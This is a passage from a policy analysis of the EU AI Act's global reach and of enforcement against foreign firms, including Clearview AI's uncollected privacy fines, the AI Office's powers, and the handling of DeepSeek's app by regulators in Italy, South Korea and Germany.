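Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accept that the Act will probably spread but worry about the consequences. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which treats a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That method suits hazards like exploding batteries but fits badly when a system erodes people's rights through many small decisions, none of them very harmful alone. Developers also do much of the work of turning the Act's broad requirements into technical ones, often relying on standards written by private bodies. Countries that copied the Act would copy these weaknesses, and the EU would find it harder to negotiate stronger protection in treaties later. Almada and Radu call this a side effect because the EU would have spread the text of its law at the expense of the values behind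 it.

Several of these predictions cannot be tested yet. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about these rules, and Engler's argument about LinkedIn depends on them. The duty to disclose chatbots has applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the notices are spreading.

Among the predictions that can be judged, Siegmann and Anderljung's about large models has held up well. Lawmakers did add rules for these models, and those rules have drawn the clearest response from foreign companies. They were also right that Washington would not pass stricter rules than Brussels. Their forecast that other legislatures would copy the Act looks weaker so far. South Korea has a broad AI law, but Crum found few signs by August 2025 that the EU's Act was becoming a model. An international declaration at the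 Paris AI summit that February echoed many of the Act's concerns without referring to it, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even that. Crum expects governments to try different approaches and borrow selectively from one another, with the EU as one participant among several. If so, the side effect that troubles Almada and Radu would also be modest, because it can spread only as far as other governments copy the Act.

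The safest guide seems to be Engler's general point that the same law will spread abroad easily through some products and hardly at all through others. Frankenreiter's evidence from privacy law and the mixture of duties in the AI Act both fit this view.

One piece of evidence from 2026 suggests a wider reach. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of the companies that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. These foreign companies are aware of the Act and think it worth mentioning to investors or customers, but the disclosures do not show that they obey it, let alone apply it outside Europe. A company may cite a law simply because the law is a business risk.

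### Who signed the code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models offers a more direct test of the Brussels effect. Thirteen independent experts drew it up to explain how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced ones. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission expects them to demonstrate compliance by other means.

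About 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission updates its list of signatories from time to time, and one version names 21 companies that accept the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

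Meta refused to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. In a statement published in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Google signed the whole code but warned that the Act could have unintended consequences.

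None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, is on the list. The same pattern appeared in 2026 with a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that about 190 organisations signed that code, including Meta, but identifies only one Chinese company among them, Lenovo, which mainly makes computers.

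Applied with care, the formula helps explain these choices. Signing adds no legal duty, so it mainly affects the cost and risk of meeting existing duties. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. For a company that intends to comply anyway, signing lowers C and F at little cost. Meta's refusal to sign therefore does not mean it is ignoring the Act. Meta may have thought the code went further than the Act and preferred to argue its case with the regulator.

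The Chinese developers have less to gain from complying than American companies do. Many European businesses use their models without buying anything from them, by downloading the weights or renting access from a host, so popularity in Europe brings them less profit. Huxiu notes that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software with Alibaba's cloud division, which gives Alibaba a sale to lose. It also suggests that a Chinese developer that signed in order to expand in Europe might attract restrictions at home on sending advanced models abroad. That is one commentator's reading, but such restrictions would be a drawback of complying that no European regulator could offset.

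The code has probably changed what its signatories do less than their number suggests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published their own safety policies before the code existed, and its safety chapter builds on the practices of companies like these. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published just before enforcement began, describes OpenAI's account of how its safety work matched the code, but OpenAI had other reasons for much of that work as well. The code's clearer contribution is to make such practices harder to abandon. A developer that dropped its safety tests to catch up with a rival would now have to explain itself to the AI Office. Because developers test one model before selling it in many countries, customers in Brazil or Japan would also benefit from the pressure from Brussels.

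### Companies that stay away

The clearest large-scale claim that EU rules drive products out of the market comes from a study of phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until autumn 2017, and about 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR came into force. They conclude that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2 percent. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by about a third in the long run.

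Google's removal of outdated apps is a serious rival explanation for the departures. The University of Oxford researchers pointed out that Google announced the policy in December 2017 and carried out its first large clean-up in 2018. The total number of apps on Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, was almost steady when the GDPR arrived. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and thought that their timing did not fit. They also found that apps asking for private information were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none, but a clean-up aimed partly at apps with poor privacy practices could produce the same difference. They could not find a part of the world to use as a comparison either. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers vanished, against 38 to 50 percent in six countries outside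 the EU. That might mean that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, or that something else caused the departures.

The fall in new apps is better supported, because entry on Apple's store also roughly halved by late 2018, and Google's clean-up cannot explain that. In an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and then decided not to release it. These developers were based in the EU, so they could not escape the law by avoiding European customers. The survey still helps measure C for small firms, and it suggests that the bottom half of the table above describes something that happens in practice.

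AI companies have mostly responded to EU rules by launching products later there than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information. Meta postponed its assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts, and launched a reduced version in March 2025. Apple said in 2024 that it would keep its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones, blaming the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, but released them there in spring 2025. In September 2025 it held back live translation through its earphones in the EU, again blaming the act, and released it there in December. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora outside the EU in December 2024 and made it available there at the end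 of February 2025.

These companies gave up a few months of European profit while they worked out what complying would cost or negotiated to reduce it. A company may also exaggerate how much a law delayed its launch. Launches often proceed country by country because of language or a shortage of computing power, and a company that can blame a delay on EU law can use it to argue for changing the rules.

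Some exclusions have lasted longer. Starting in 2024, Meta's licences for its Llama models that handle both images and text gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that other firms had built on the models. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The Brussels Times article also reports that some American companies have redesigned only their European services, or made separate versions for Europe, instead of applying EU rules across the business.

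Most of these cases concern the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, because the AI Act's main duties are too recent to have produced many. The cases still show that the largest companies, which have the most to lose by leaving, usually come back, and that they will accept a separate European version if it lets them return sooner.

### The effect on poorer countries

Some critics think the Brussels effect is too strong. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls it "regulatory imperialism". Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have no vote on EU laws, but they feel pressure to copy them in order to trade. In privacy law, the main instrument is the adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that another country protects personal data about as well as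 the EU does. Companies can then send data there freely. ITIF cites research that such decisions raise digital trade by up to 14 percent. When ITIF wrote, the Commission had made 16 adequacy decisions, and Argentina and Uruguay were the only beneficiaries in the Global South. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa had all passed laws resembling the GDPR without receiving one.

ITIF argues that imitating the EU was expensive for these countries, because they had to set up regulators they could barely afford and local firms spent money on compliance that they could have spent on products. Some of its figures are weak evidence for this. It reports that restrictions on moving data cut South Africa's economic output by 9.1 percent between 2013 and 2018, but nearly all of that period came before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Its argument about adequacy is stronger, because the EU asked for costly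 changes and often did not grant adequacy status in return.

Bradford replies that a poorer country can gain by borrowing EU laws. Writing a good technology law takes expertise that a small ministry may lack, and EU laws are detailed, available in many languages and already tested on large companies. Foreign authorities can also follow up an EU investigation for much less than it would cost to start their own. If a company applies an EU rule everywhere, people in a country with no such law get the protection without their government spending anything.

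Borrowing EU rules benefits a government that chooses to do so, but ITIF's complaint is about governments that felt they had little choice. Even when people abroad get the protection for free, they can be worse off if it makes a product more expensive and they would have preferred the cheaper one. Frankenreiter notes this of any rule that spreads because of the cost of running two versions. Governments face less pressure to copy the AI Act, since it has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions and copying it gives a country no general right to sell AI in Europe.

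Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a recruitment software firm in Nairobi that wants to keep its European clients will have to document and test its system to much the same standard as Microsoft. The Act makes some allowances for small firms, such as lower maximum fines, but the work does not shrink in proportion to sales. If the firm's European profit is 2 million euros and compliance costs 6 million, it will give up its European clients, and a larger company that can spread the cost over more customers will probably take them.

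## Enforcing orders and fines against a company with no local office

A company considering whether to ignore a foreign law has to estimate how likely the regulator is to collect a fine, which is p in the formula above. For a company with no office, staff or money in the territory, the best evidence comes from Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. European privacy regulators began fining it in 2022, and it has contested only one of the fines.

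### Five fines against Clearview AI

Clearview, based in New York, uses automated programs called crawlers to search public web pages for pictures of faces. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), software turns each face into facial vectors, numbers that describe its features, and stores them with the picture and related data. When a client uploads a photograph, the system compares its vectors with the stored ones and sends the client a report of the closest matches. Clearview sells this service mainly to police forces and national security bodies. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, cites the company's own figure of more than 60 billion photographs.

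Clearview's database includes millions of Europeans because their pictures are on the web, but the company has hardly any business in Europe. According to *UK – Empty threats?*, by the law firm Linklaters, at least five British law enforcement bodies tried the tool and ran 721 searches, and those trials were Clearview's only business in Britain. Regulators therefore relied on the GDPR's monitoring trigger.

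| Country | Decision | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Appeal, still undecided |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Further €5.2 million in April 2023 |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Threat of up to €5.1 million more |

The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting their residents' faces and to delete those it had. France gave it two months to show that it had obeyed. The company sent no proof, so the French regulator added the €5.2 million, according to *Facial recognition* (2023) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The Dutch regulator published its fine in September 2024. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*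 reports that Clearview did not object in time and so lost the right to appeal. The EU fines and the French addition total €95.7 million, or just over €100 million if the Dutch penalties reach their ceiling.

Clearview had paid none of the fines by April 2025 and did not appear to have deleted the data, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia. In October 2025, noyb still described the fines as unpaid, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

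Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, argued that the company could not delete French residents because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French. That is true of a single picture, but Clearview has accepted a rougher method in the United States. In litigation in Illinois, which has a strict biometric data law, it promised to block searches of photographs taken in the state and to skip websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. Linklaters notes that the British regulator would have accepted similar steps for UK residents. Clearview did not take those steps, though they would have missed many people.

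American courts obtained more from Clearview than any European regulator did. In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives people whose faces were in its database a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about 52 million dollars. The complaint was much the same as the European regulators', but the American court had power over the company and everything it owned.

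### The British appeal

The British case is the only European one that has led judges to examine whether data protection law covers Clearview at all. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, first proposed a fine of £17.5 million. John Edwards, the Commissioner who later issued a smaller fine, told Politico that he had offered to waive it if Clearview deleted the data and stayed out of the UK. Clearview declined, which suggests that it was more worried about deletion than about the fine. In October 2026 it argued in court that a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

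Clearview won the first appeal in 2023. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, accepted that the company's work was related to monitoring, because its clients used the results to watch people. But the clients were foreign police and security bodies, and the tribunal held that European data law does not apply to the activities of foreign governments. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First-tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains that the Commissioner therefore had no power over Clearview.

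On 6 October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. They held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have reserved for themselves, such as their own national security. Clearview is a private company, and selling to states does not bring it within the exclusion. The judges also read "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting personal data for later profiling, even if no human is watching. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reports that they compared this to a CCTV camera, which monitors a street as soon as it starts recording, whether or not anyone reviews the footage.

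This interpretation could affect AI developers who collect web pages for training. It would cover a developer that gathers photographs and posts to build profiles of individuals. A developer that gathers text to teach a model grammar and general knowledge has a better defence because its purpose is not to profile people, though the text contains plenty of personal data.

Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, Clearview must show that it does not itself monitor anyone, and also either that its work is unrelated to its clients' monitoring or that serving foreign states takes that work outside the law's scope (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had become public by early December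 2026.

Even if the Commissioner won, collecting the fine would take a long time. The case would go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine is right. British law bars the Commissioner from collecting until the appeals end. The Commissioner could then ask the High Court to order payment, and a company that disobeys such an order is in contempt of court. Linklaters doubted that even a court order would work against a company with no presence in the country.

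### Why the fines go uncollected

Collection of the Greek fine stalled because the regulator has to deliver its decision to the company, and Clearview had nobody in the EU to receive it. The Greek foreign ministry therefore sent the papers to the consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. According to an internal consular note from September 2024, which Solomon obtained, no company representative came to collect them. Italy tried the same route and got no reply.

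Greece would not have collected any money even if delivery had succeeded. Its revenue authority collects such fines and can take the money from a debtor's assets in the country. Clearview has no assets there and, as far as anyone has found, none elsewhere in the EU. The Greek regulator told Solomon that it could not begin the usual collection procedure.

The money is in the United States, where Greek officials cannot seize it. They would need an American court to enforce the Greek decision as a debt. American courts routinely enforce foreign civil judgments, so a Greek supplier that won damages against a New York customer could probably collect them there. But American courts do not enforce foreign fines, penalties or taxes, as The Legal 500's *Enforcement of Judgments in Civil and Commercial Matters* (2022) explains. Under the leading case, the US Supreme Court's 1892 decision in *Huntington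 v Attrill*, a court asks whether the foreign law is meant to punish an offence against the public or to compensate an injured person. A privacy fine is a punishment, and the money goes to the state.

The EDPB commissioned a lawyer, Helena Kastlová, to find out whether European regulators could enforce the GDPR against companies with no office in Europe. Kastlová (2024) concluded in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* that fines would very probably be unenforceable in the United States, even if a European court confirmed them first. An American judge could in theory enforce a fine out of courtesy to a foreign state, but Kastlová knew of no case where one had done so.

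Courts in most countries refuse to enforce other states' penal laws, because doing so would make their own officials carry out policies that their legislature never adopted. The rule therefore has little to do with American attitudes to privacy. A Greek court would have no more reason to collect an American regulator's fine from a shop in Athens than an American court has to collect a Greek one from an American company.

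Governments can override the rule by treaty, but no treaty between the United States and EU countries covers privacy fines. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy enforcer, has agreements with the Dutch and Irish regulators, but these are voluntary and cover only conduct that both countries prohibit. Under the EU-US data privacy framework, the FTC can act against American companies that break the framework's principles. The framework binds only companies that have signed up, and it does not help collect a fine that a European regulator has already imposed. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* notes that a US statute of 2000 allows foreign governments to ask the Attorney General for help with certain penal judgments. That statute, however, concerns the confiscation of criminal proceeds.

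Kastlová also thinks the EU made enforcement harder for itself. States usually justify laws on foreign conduct by pointing to a substantial effect at home, but the GDPR applies without one. A foreign court may find this excessive and refuse to help for that reason too. Kastlová adds that unenforceable rules may damage the law's credibility, and that lawmakers should have considered this before leaving the problem to regulators. The criticism is fair, but a narrower GDPR would not have made Clearview pay, because the bar on enforcing foreign penalties applies however strong the company's link to the country that fined it.

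### Attempts to get round the problem

Since American courts do enforce compensation, Kastlová suggests that regulators refer victims to courts at home to sue for damages. If 10,000 Dutch residents each won €500, an American court could in principle enforce the €5 million, although it would refuse to enforce a fine of the same size. The American court would first ask whether the Dutch court had proper jurisdiction over a company with no Dutch business, and Clearview would contest that. Regulators might also recover some costs, since an Arizona court once recognised a foreign award for the expense of an investigation.

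France has reportedly asked the FTC for help. The Italian regulator consulted the state's lawyers, who advised it to hire an American law firm. Neither step had led to a payment by the time Solomon published its investigation.

The Dutch regulator could reach Dutch organisations, so it warned them that using Clearview could bring them large fines. This is the same approach as regulating the downstream company, and it probably keeps the product out of the Netherlands, since a Dutch police force has a budget and a minister to answer to. But it doesn't help Dutch people already in the database, whom police in Texas can still look up.

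The regulator also said it would investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are liable if they know of a breach, have the authority to stop it and fail to act, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. American courts would refuse to enforce a fine on a director in New York, just as they would a fine on the company, but a director may want to visit Amsterdam or keep money in a European bank.

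noyb took that idea further on 28 October 2025 by filing a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR allows member states to add criminal penalties for breaches, and Austria has done so. A prosecution would let the authorities use criminal procedures that work across the EU. The managers could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe, where the police could arrest them as the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons.

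Criminal charges would also let prosecutors use the treaties under which the United States and EU states help each other's criminal investigations. That might produce evidence, but extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and collecting public photographs is generally legal in the United States. The realistic threat to Clearview's managers is therefore that they could no longer visit Europe safely. The prosecutors had announced no decision on the complaint by early December 2026.

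### Companies within reach

In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok a much larger amount, €530 million, for sending European users' data to China without adequate protection, and ordered it to bring the transfers into line with the GDPR or suspend them. TikTok could not ignore the fine because, although it is Chinese-owned, it has its European headquarters in Dublin, employs thousands of people there, and earns large sums from advertising across the EU.

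TikTok went to court, and in June 2026 the Irish regulator was reconsidering the transfer ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). Under Irish law, a court must confirm a privacy fine before the regulator can collect it, and an appeal delays that confirmation. So a regulator may wait years for the money even when the company has a local office.

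In December 2024 the Italian privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, mainly for training the model on personal data without a proper legal basis and without telling people. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The only further appeal is to Italy's Court of Cassation, on points of law.

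The important difference is that TikTok and OpenAI, unlike Clearview, had assets in Europe that a court could seize. Both have Irish subsidiaries and paying European customers. Nationality made no difference, since OpenAI and Clearview are both American. The strength of the legal case didn't explain it either. Clearview's EU fines are final but have brought in no money so far, while the fine on OpenAI failed because the company had good reason to fight it.

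A company can also sell in a country without an office there, as DeepSeek did when Italy ordered it to stop handling Italian users' data. Its customers' money may pass through local banks, payment firms or app stores, and a court can order those businesses to hand it over. This works best against paid services, because a free chatbot generates very few payments for a creditor to intercept.

Clearview is an extreme case because it takes pictures from Europe but sells its product elsewhere, so it loses almost nothing if it is excluded from the European market. Most AI developers want European customers and would respond differently to orders and fines. The AI developer most like Clearview would be one that trained on European data, had no office in Europe and refused to sell there.

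### The authorised representative

EU law tries to solve this problem by requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Article 27 of the GDPR applies to companies with no EU office that the law covers because they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The representative must be in one of the member states where those people are. Public bodies are exempt, and so are companies that handle data only occasionally and at low risk. The representative is often a specialist firm with many such clients. It deals with regulators and with people who want to see or delete their data, and it keeps a record of how the company handles data.

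The representative does not pay the company's fines. Early guidance could be read as letting regulators fine the representative in the company's place, but the EDPB softened the wording in its final version. Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope* explains that regulators can now start enforcement "through" a representative. The representative is directly liable only for its own duties of keeping the records and giving regulators the information they request. In 2021 the High Court in London took a similar view in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions*, rejecting an attempt to sue a representative for a foreign company's breaches.

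The limit has a practical purpose, because few small firms would agree to represent a company like Clearview if they might owe €100 million on its behalf. But other EU laws are stricter. A foreign maker of medical devices must have a representative that can be liable alongside it for defective products. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regulators can hold the representative liable for the platform's breaches. A representative facing that risk would want insurance or a deposit from its client, which would make some of the client's money easier to collect.

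The AI Act is closer to the GDPR model. Article 22 requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative before they offer the system in the EU, and Article 54 does the same for general-purpose models. Developers of open-weight models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documents, keep copies for ten years and answer the authorities' questions. If it thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authorities why.

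A representative under Article 22 can be fined for failing in its own duties, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply only to providers. The EU therefore cannot collect those fines from a Hangzhou developer's representative in Dublin. Appointing a representative does give the AI Office an address for its letters and a set of documents within its reach, which Greece did not have with Clearview.

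In May 2021 the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €525,000 against Locatefamily.com because the site had no EU representative. The site published people's addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge, and people in the EU had no easy way to have their details removed. The regulator also threatened €20,000 for every further two weeks without a representative, up to €120,000. More than two years later the regulator was still looking for a way to collect the fine, and how to do so was the main question Kastlová had to answer.

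The duty to appoint a representative works on companies that were already willing to deal with the regulator. Clearview did not appoint one, and the Dutch regulator simply added this to its list of breaches. The AI Act has one advantage here, because a model or system needs a representative before it goes on the EU market. If it has none, the authorities have a reason to remove it, even if they can never collect a fine from its maker.

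### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to require documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing is itself punishable by a fine. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give the evaluators access to the model through an API or by other means, which can include the source code.

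GDPR regulators cannot search an office in San Francisco without American consent, but under this arrangement an evaluator in Brussels can send test questions to a model there if the developer provides an account. Refusing to provide one is a separate breach, so the AI Office can punish the developer without first proving that the model is unsafe.

The Office can also require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. It can order the provider to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same limit as for the transparency duties. It can do so when a provider breaches the model rules, refuses to answer or gives misleading answers, denies access, or disobeys an order.

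Clearview's fines depended on separate regulators, each with its own collection law. The Commission can impose a single fine, and under the EU treaties the courts of every member state must enforce it, so a developer with an office in Dublin can't shield money it keeps in Frankfurt. But the Commission can no more make an American or Chinese court enforce its fine than the Greek regulator could. If a developer has no assets in the EU, a fine of 3 percent of its turnover is as hard to collect as a fine of €20 million.

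On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models met the Act's criteria, prepared the documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking the requests seriously, but it also saw the Office's approach at first hand and found it very cooperative before August.

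A request for information is an easy way for the Office to find out which foreign developers it can reach. Alibaba runs data centres in Germany and sells cloud services to European companies, so it has assets and customers to lose if it does not answer. A Chinese developer that only publishes weights has neither. The Office could fine such a developer for not answering, but it would be left with an unpaid fine, as the Greek and Dutch regulators were, and would have to rely on removing the model from the market.

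The AI Office also has to choose its cases, because it is small. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, including engineers, lawyers, economists and administrators, and it has other work besides supervising models, such as promoting European AI. Investigating a developer with a European subsidiary can lead to changed conduct or a collected fine, while the same effort spent on an absent developer may end like the Clearview case. The office therefore has good reason to assign most of its engineers to companies with a European presence. That gives developers some reason not to open an office in Europe, which weakens the rules overall because they are harder to enforce against companies without one.

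## App stores as enforcers

In 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was breaking EU privacy law but decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, as Matussek reported in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany*. Instead, she told Apple and Google, which distributed the app in Germany, that it was illegal there.

Apple and Google are much easier for regulators to reach than a developer in Hangzhou. Their European stores belong to Irish companies, Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which have staff, property and income in the EU. After the Court of Justice ruled against Apple in a tax case in 2024, Ireland received about €14 billion in back tax and interest. The chance that a government imposes and collects a penalty, p, is therefore high for these companies.

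Apple and Google control how most people install software. Nearly every smartphone outside China runs Apple's iOS or Google's Android. In most countries, ordinary iPhone users can install apps only from Apple's store. Android allows other sources, but most of its users rely on Google's store.

Apple regularly removes apps from a country's store when that country's government orders it to. Its transparency report for 2022 listed 1,474 apps removed at governments' demand, 1,435 of them in mainland China. In 2023 Apple also removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the country's rules on generative AI came into force. Foreign developers without a Chinese licence could not prevent these removals.

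### Italy: the app left before the order

The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores by the next day, according to Reuters' *Italy's regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection*. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had itself withdrawn the app.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop handling the data of people in Italy, and warned of criminal penalties and fines if they disobeyed. It placed no duty on Apple or Google. The regulator had checked the stores on 30 January and found the app gone, but the chatbot's website still worked in Italy. New users had trouble registering, which DeepSeek blamed on cyberattacks, while existing users could log in as usual.

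DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had never planned to enter the Italian market, but its later dealings with another Italian authority seem inconsistent with that. AGCM (2025), which enforces competition and consumer law, opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. DeepSeek asked to see the file, attended a hearing and offered commitments. It would put permanent warnings in Italian on the chat and registration pages, translate its terms of use and show them automatically to visitors with Italian internet addresses. It also promised to work on reducing the errors. AGCM accepted the offer in December 2025 and said that this would be the first national version of the site.

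The Garante's ban was still in force a month later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj 2026), a survey of regulators' responses to the company. So DeepSeek was preparing an Italian version of a service that Italian law forbade it to provide in its existing form. The other authority had asked for a warning and a translation, which take a developer very little effort, but satisfying the Garante could have meant changing where DeepSeek stored data and its legal basis for using them.

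### South Korea: ten weeks from withdrawal to relaunch

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea in mid-January 2025. About 1.2 million people there used it on smartphones in the fourth week of that month, second only to ChatGPT, according to the market researcher Wiseapp Retail. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the Korean privacy regulator, sent its first questions by email on 31 January because DeepSeek had no representative in the country.

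The commission soon found that DeepSeek was passing data to other companies without telling users. DeepSeek withdrew the app from both Korean stores on the evening of 15 February at the commission's request. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reported that people who already had the app, or who used DeepSeek on a computer, could keep using it. An investigator at the commission advised them to delete the app or avoid entering personal information.

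The suspension gave DeepSeek a reason to fix the problems quickly. It appointed a local representative. On 17 March it began letting users refuse to have their questions used for training, and on 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It also introduced an age check, because its terms excluded children under 14 but nothing had stopped them from signing up. On 10 April it stopped sending the text of users' questions to Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the same group as TikTok. DeepSeek had defended this as a security measure, but the commission thought sending the questions themselves was unnecessary.

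The commission published its findings on 24 April and recommended further changes, including the deletion of the text already sent to Volcano Engine. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that the recommendations would have the force of an official correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. The app returned on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that the company accepted the recommendations, whereas Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. DeepSeek had to report on its progress within 60 days, and the commission planned inspections at least twice a year.

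Christakis and Raj partly attribute the difference between DeepSeek's behaviour in Korea and in Europe to the reputation of the Korean regulator, which had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also mention the incentives of the Korean market and a local representative whom the regulator could hold to account. The content of the demands probably mattered too. The regulator wanted consent, disclosure and a legal basis for sending data abroad, and DeepSeek could supply most of that by rewriting documents and changing some settings, without moving its servers out of China.

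Apple and Google did very little in either country. DeepSeek removed its own listing, as any developer can, and it also chose to relaunch in Korea. The Korean case is therefore good evidence that losing new downloads can influence a developer that wants access to a market, but it doesn't show what the stores would do if the developer refused.

### Germany: the stores decline

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to remove its apps from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek refused. It would have struggled to meet those conditions because the European Commission has not declared China's protection of personal data adequate, and the commissioner found that DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data were safe from the Chinese authorities.

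On 27 June Kamp sent Apple and Google notices under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, reporting the app as illegal content. She had worked with three other German state regulators and had informed the federal agency that enforces the Act in Germany. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* called such a block a novelty, since privacy regulators normally punish breaches with fines.

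In August the website Pulse-Z quoted Google as saying that it did not intend to remove the app, and reported that Apple had not replied. Both companies later refused to block it, according to the *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of Berlin's commissioner for data protection and freedom of information. The commissioner announced a complaint to the stores under Article 20 of the Act, which lets people who report content contest a platform's decision within the company. If that failed, she could take the dispute to an outside settlement body under Article 21, but such a body cannot impose a binding solution.

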